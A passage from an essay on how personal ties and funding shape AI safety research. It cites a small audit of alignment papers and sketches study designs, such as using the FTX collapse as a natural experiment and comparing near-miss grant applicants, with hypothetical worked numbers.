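Many safety papers also go unchecked. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie concludes that independent checking can't be common, but with so few papers the true rate could be as high as 28%. Navaie, who proposes a code of practice that would require independent checks, also coded all ten papers alone. A larger study with a second coder is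 under way. If the result holds, it would help explain why personal ties matter in this field, since readers of an unchecked result have to rely partly on what they know about the people who produced it.

### How one could measure the effect of a tie

Like friends, co-authors may have come together because they already agreed, and a foundation may have chosen researchers for their views or changed those views with its money. All of these possibilities would produce the same links in a network, so researchers couldn't distinguish them by using a larger sample. Co-authorship data also omit most of the ties in the earlier cases, such as the fact that Karnofsky and Amodei shared a house.

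The collapse of FTX could help show how funders influence research because it cut off the Future Fund's money for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work the fund supported. A study could follow the fund's grantees for several years and compare them with similar researchers who had other funders.

Suppose 40% of the grantees' papers were about AI safety before the collapse and 25% afterwards, while the comparison group's share rose from 30% to 35%. The grantees' share fell by 15 percentage points when it would otherwise have been expected to rise by 5, so the estimated effect of losing the money is a fall of 20 points. Looking only at the grantees would have understated the effect.

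If the grantees continued safety research after their grants ended, the result would be harder to interpret, because they might always have intended to do it or the grant might have permanently changed their interests. Distinguishing these explanations would also require knowing what they worked on before their first grant. The professors who took the money without sharing the ideology would be the most informative group. A professor who moved into safety with the grant and left when it ended was probably motivated by the money.

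ChatGPT came out in the same month as the collapse, so the comparison would be valid only if ChatGPT affected both groups about equally. Other funders may also have supported some of the best grantees after the collapse, which would hide part of the effect. Papers can take a year or more to appear, so the first ones after the collapse would mostly describe work that the fund had already paid for.

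Even a clean result would measure the effect of money, and researchers would learn little from it about friendship. To study friendship, they would need a relationship to change while the budget stayed the same, as when a grantmaker moves to another job. If the grantmaker's friends had won grants more often than equally good strangers, and stopped doing so under a successor, personal ties would be the likely reason. Coefficient Giving already requires staff to declare their close relationships, so it may hold much of the necessary data. It could let an outside researcher analyse the declarations without publishing names. The test would still miss some influence, because a grantmaker who has left can keep advising their successor.

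Another approach is to compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. This requires reviewers to score applications, which AI safety funders often don't do, and it requires many applicants. In the Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition, about eight projects won only because Open Philanthropy added money. Suppose six of those eight researchers were still working on safety five years later, compared with three of the eight who came next in the ranking. Even if the grants had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large nearly a third of the time. A convincing study would have to combine many rounds from several funders.
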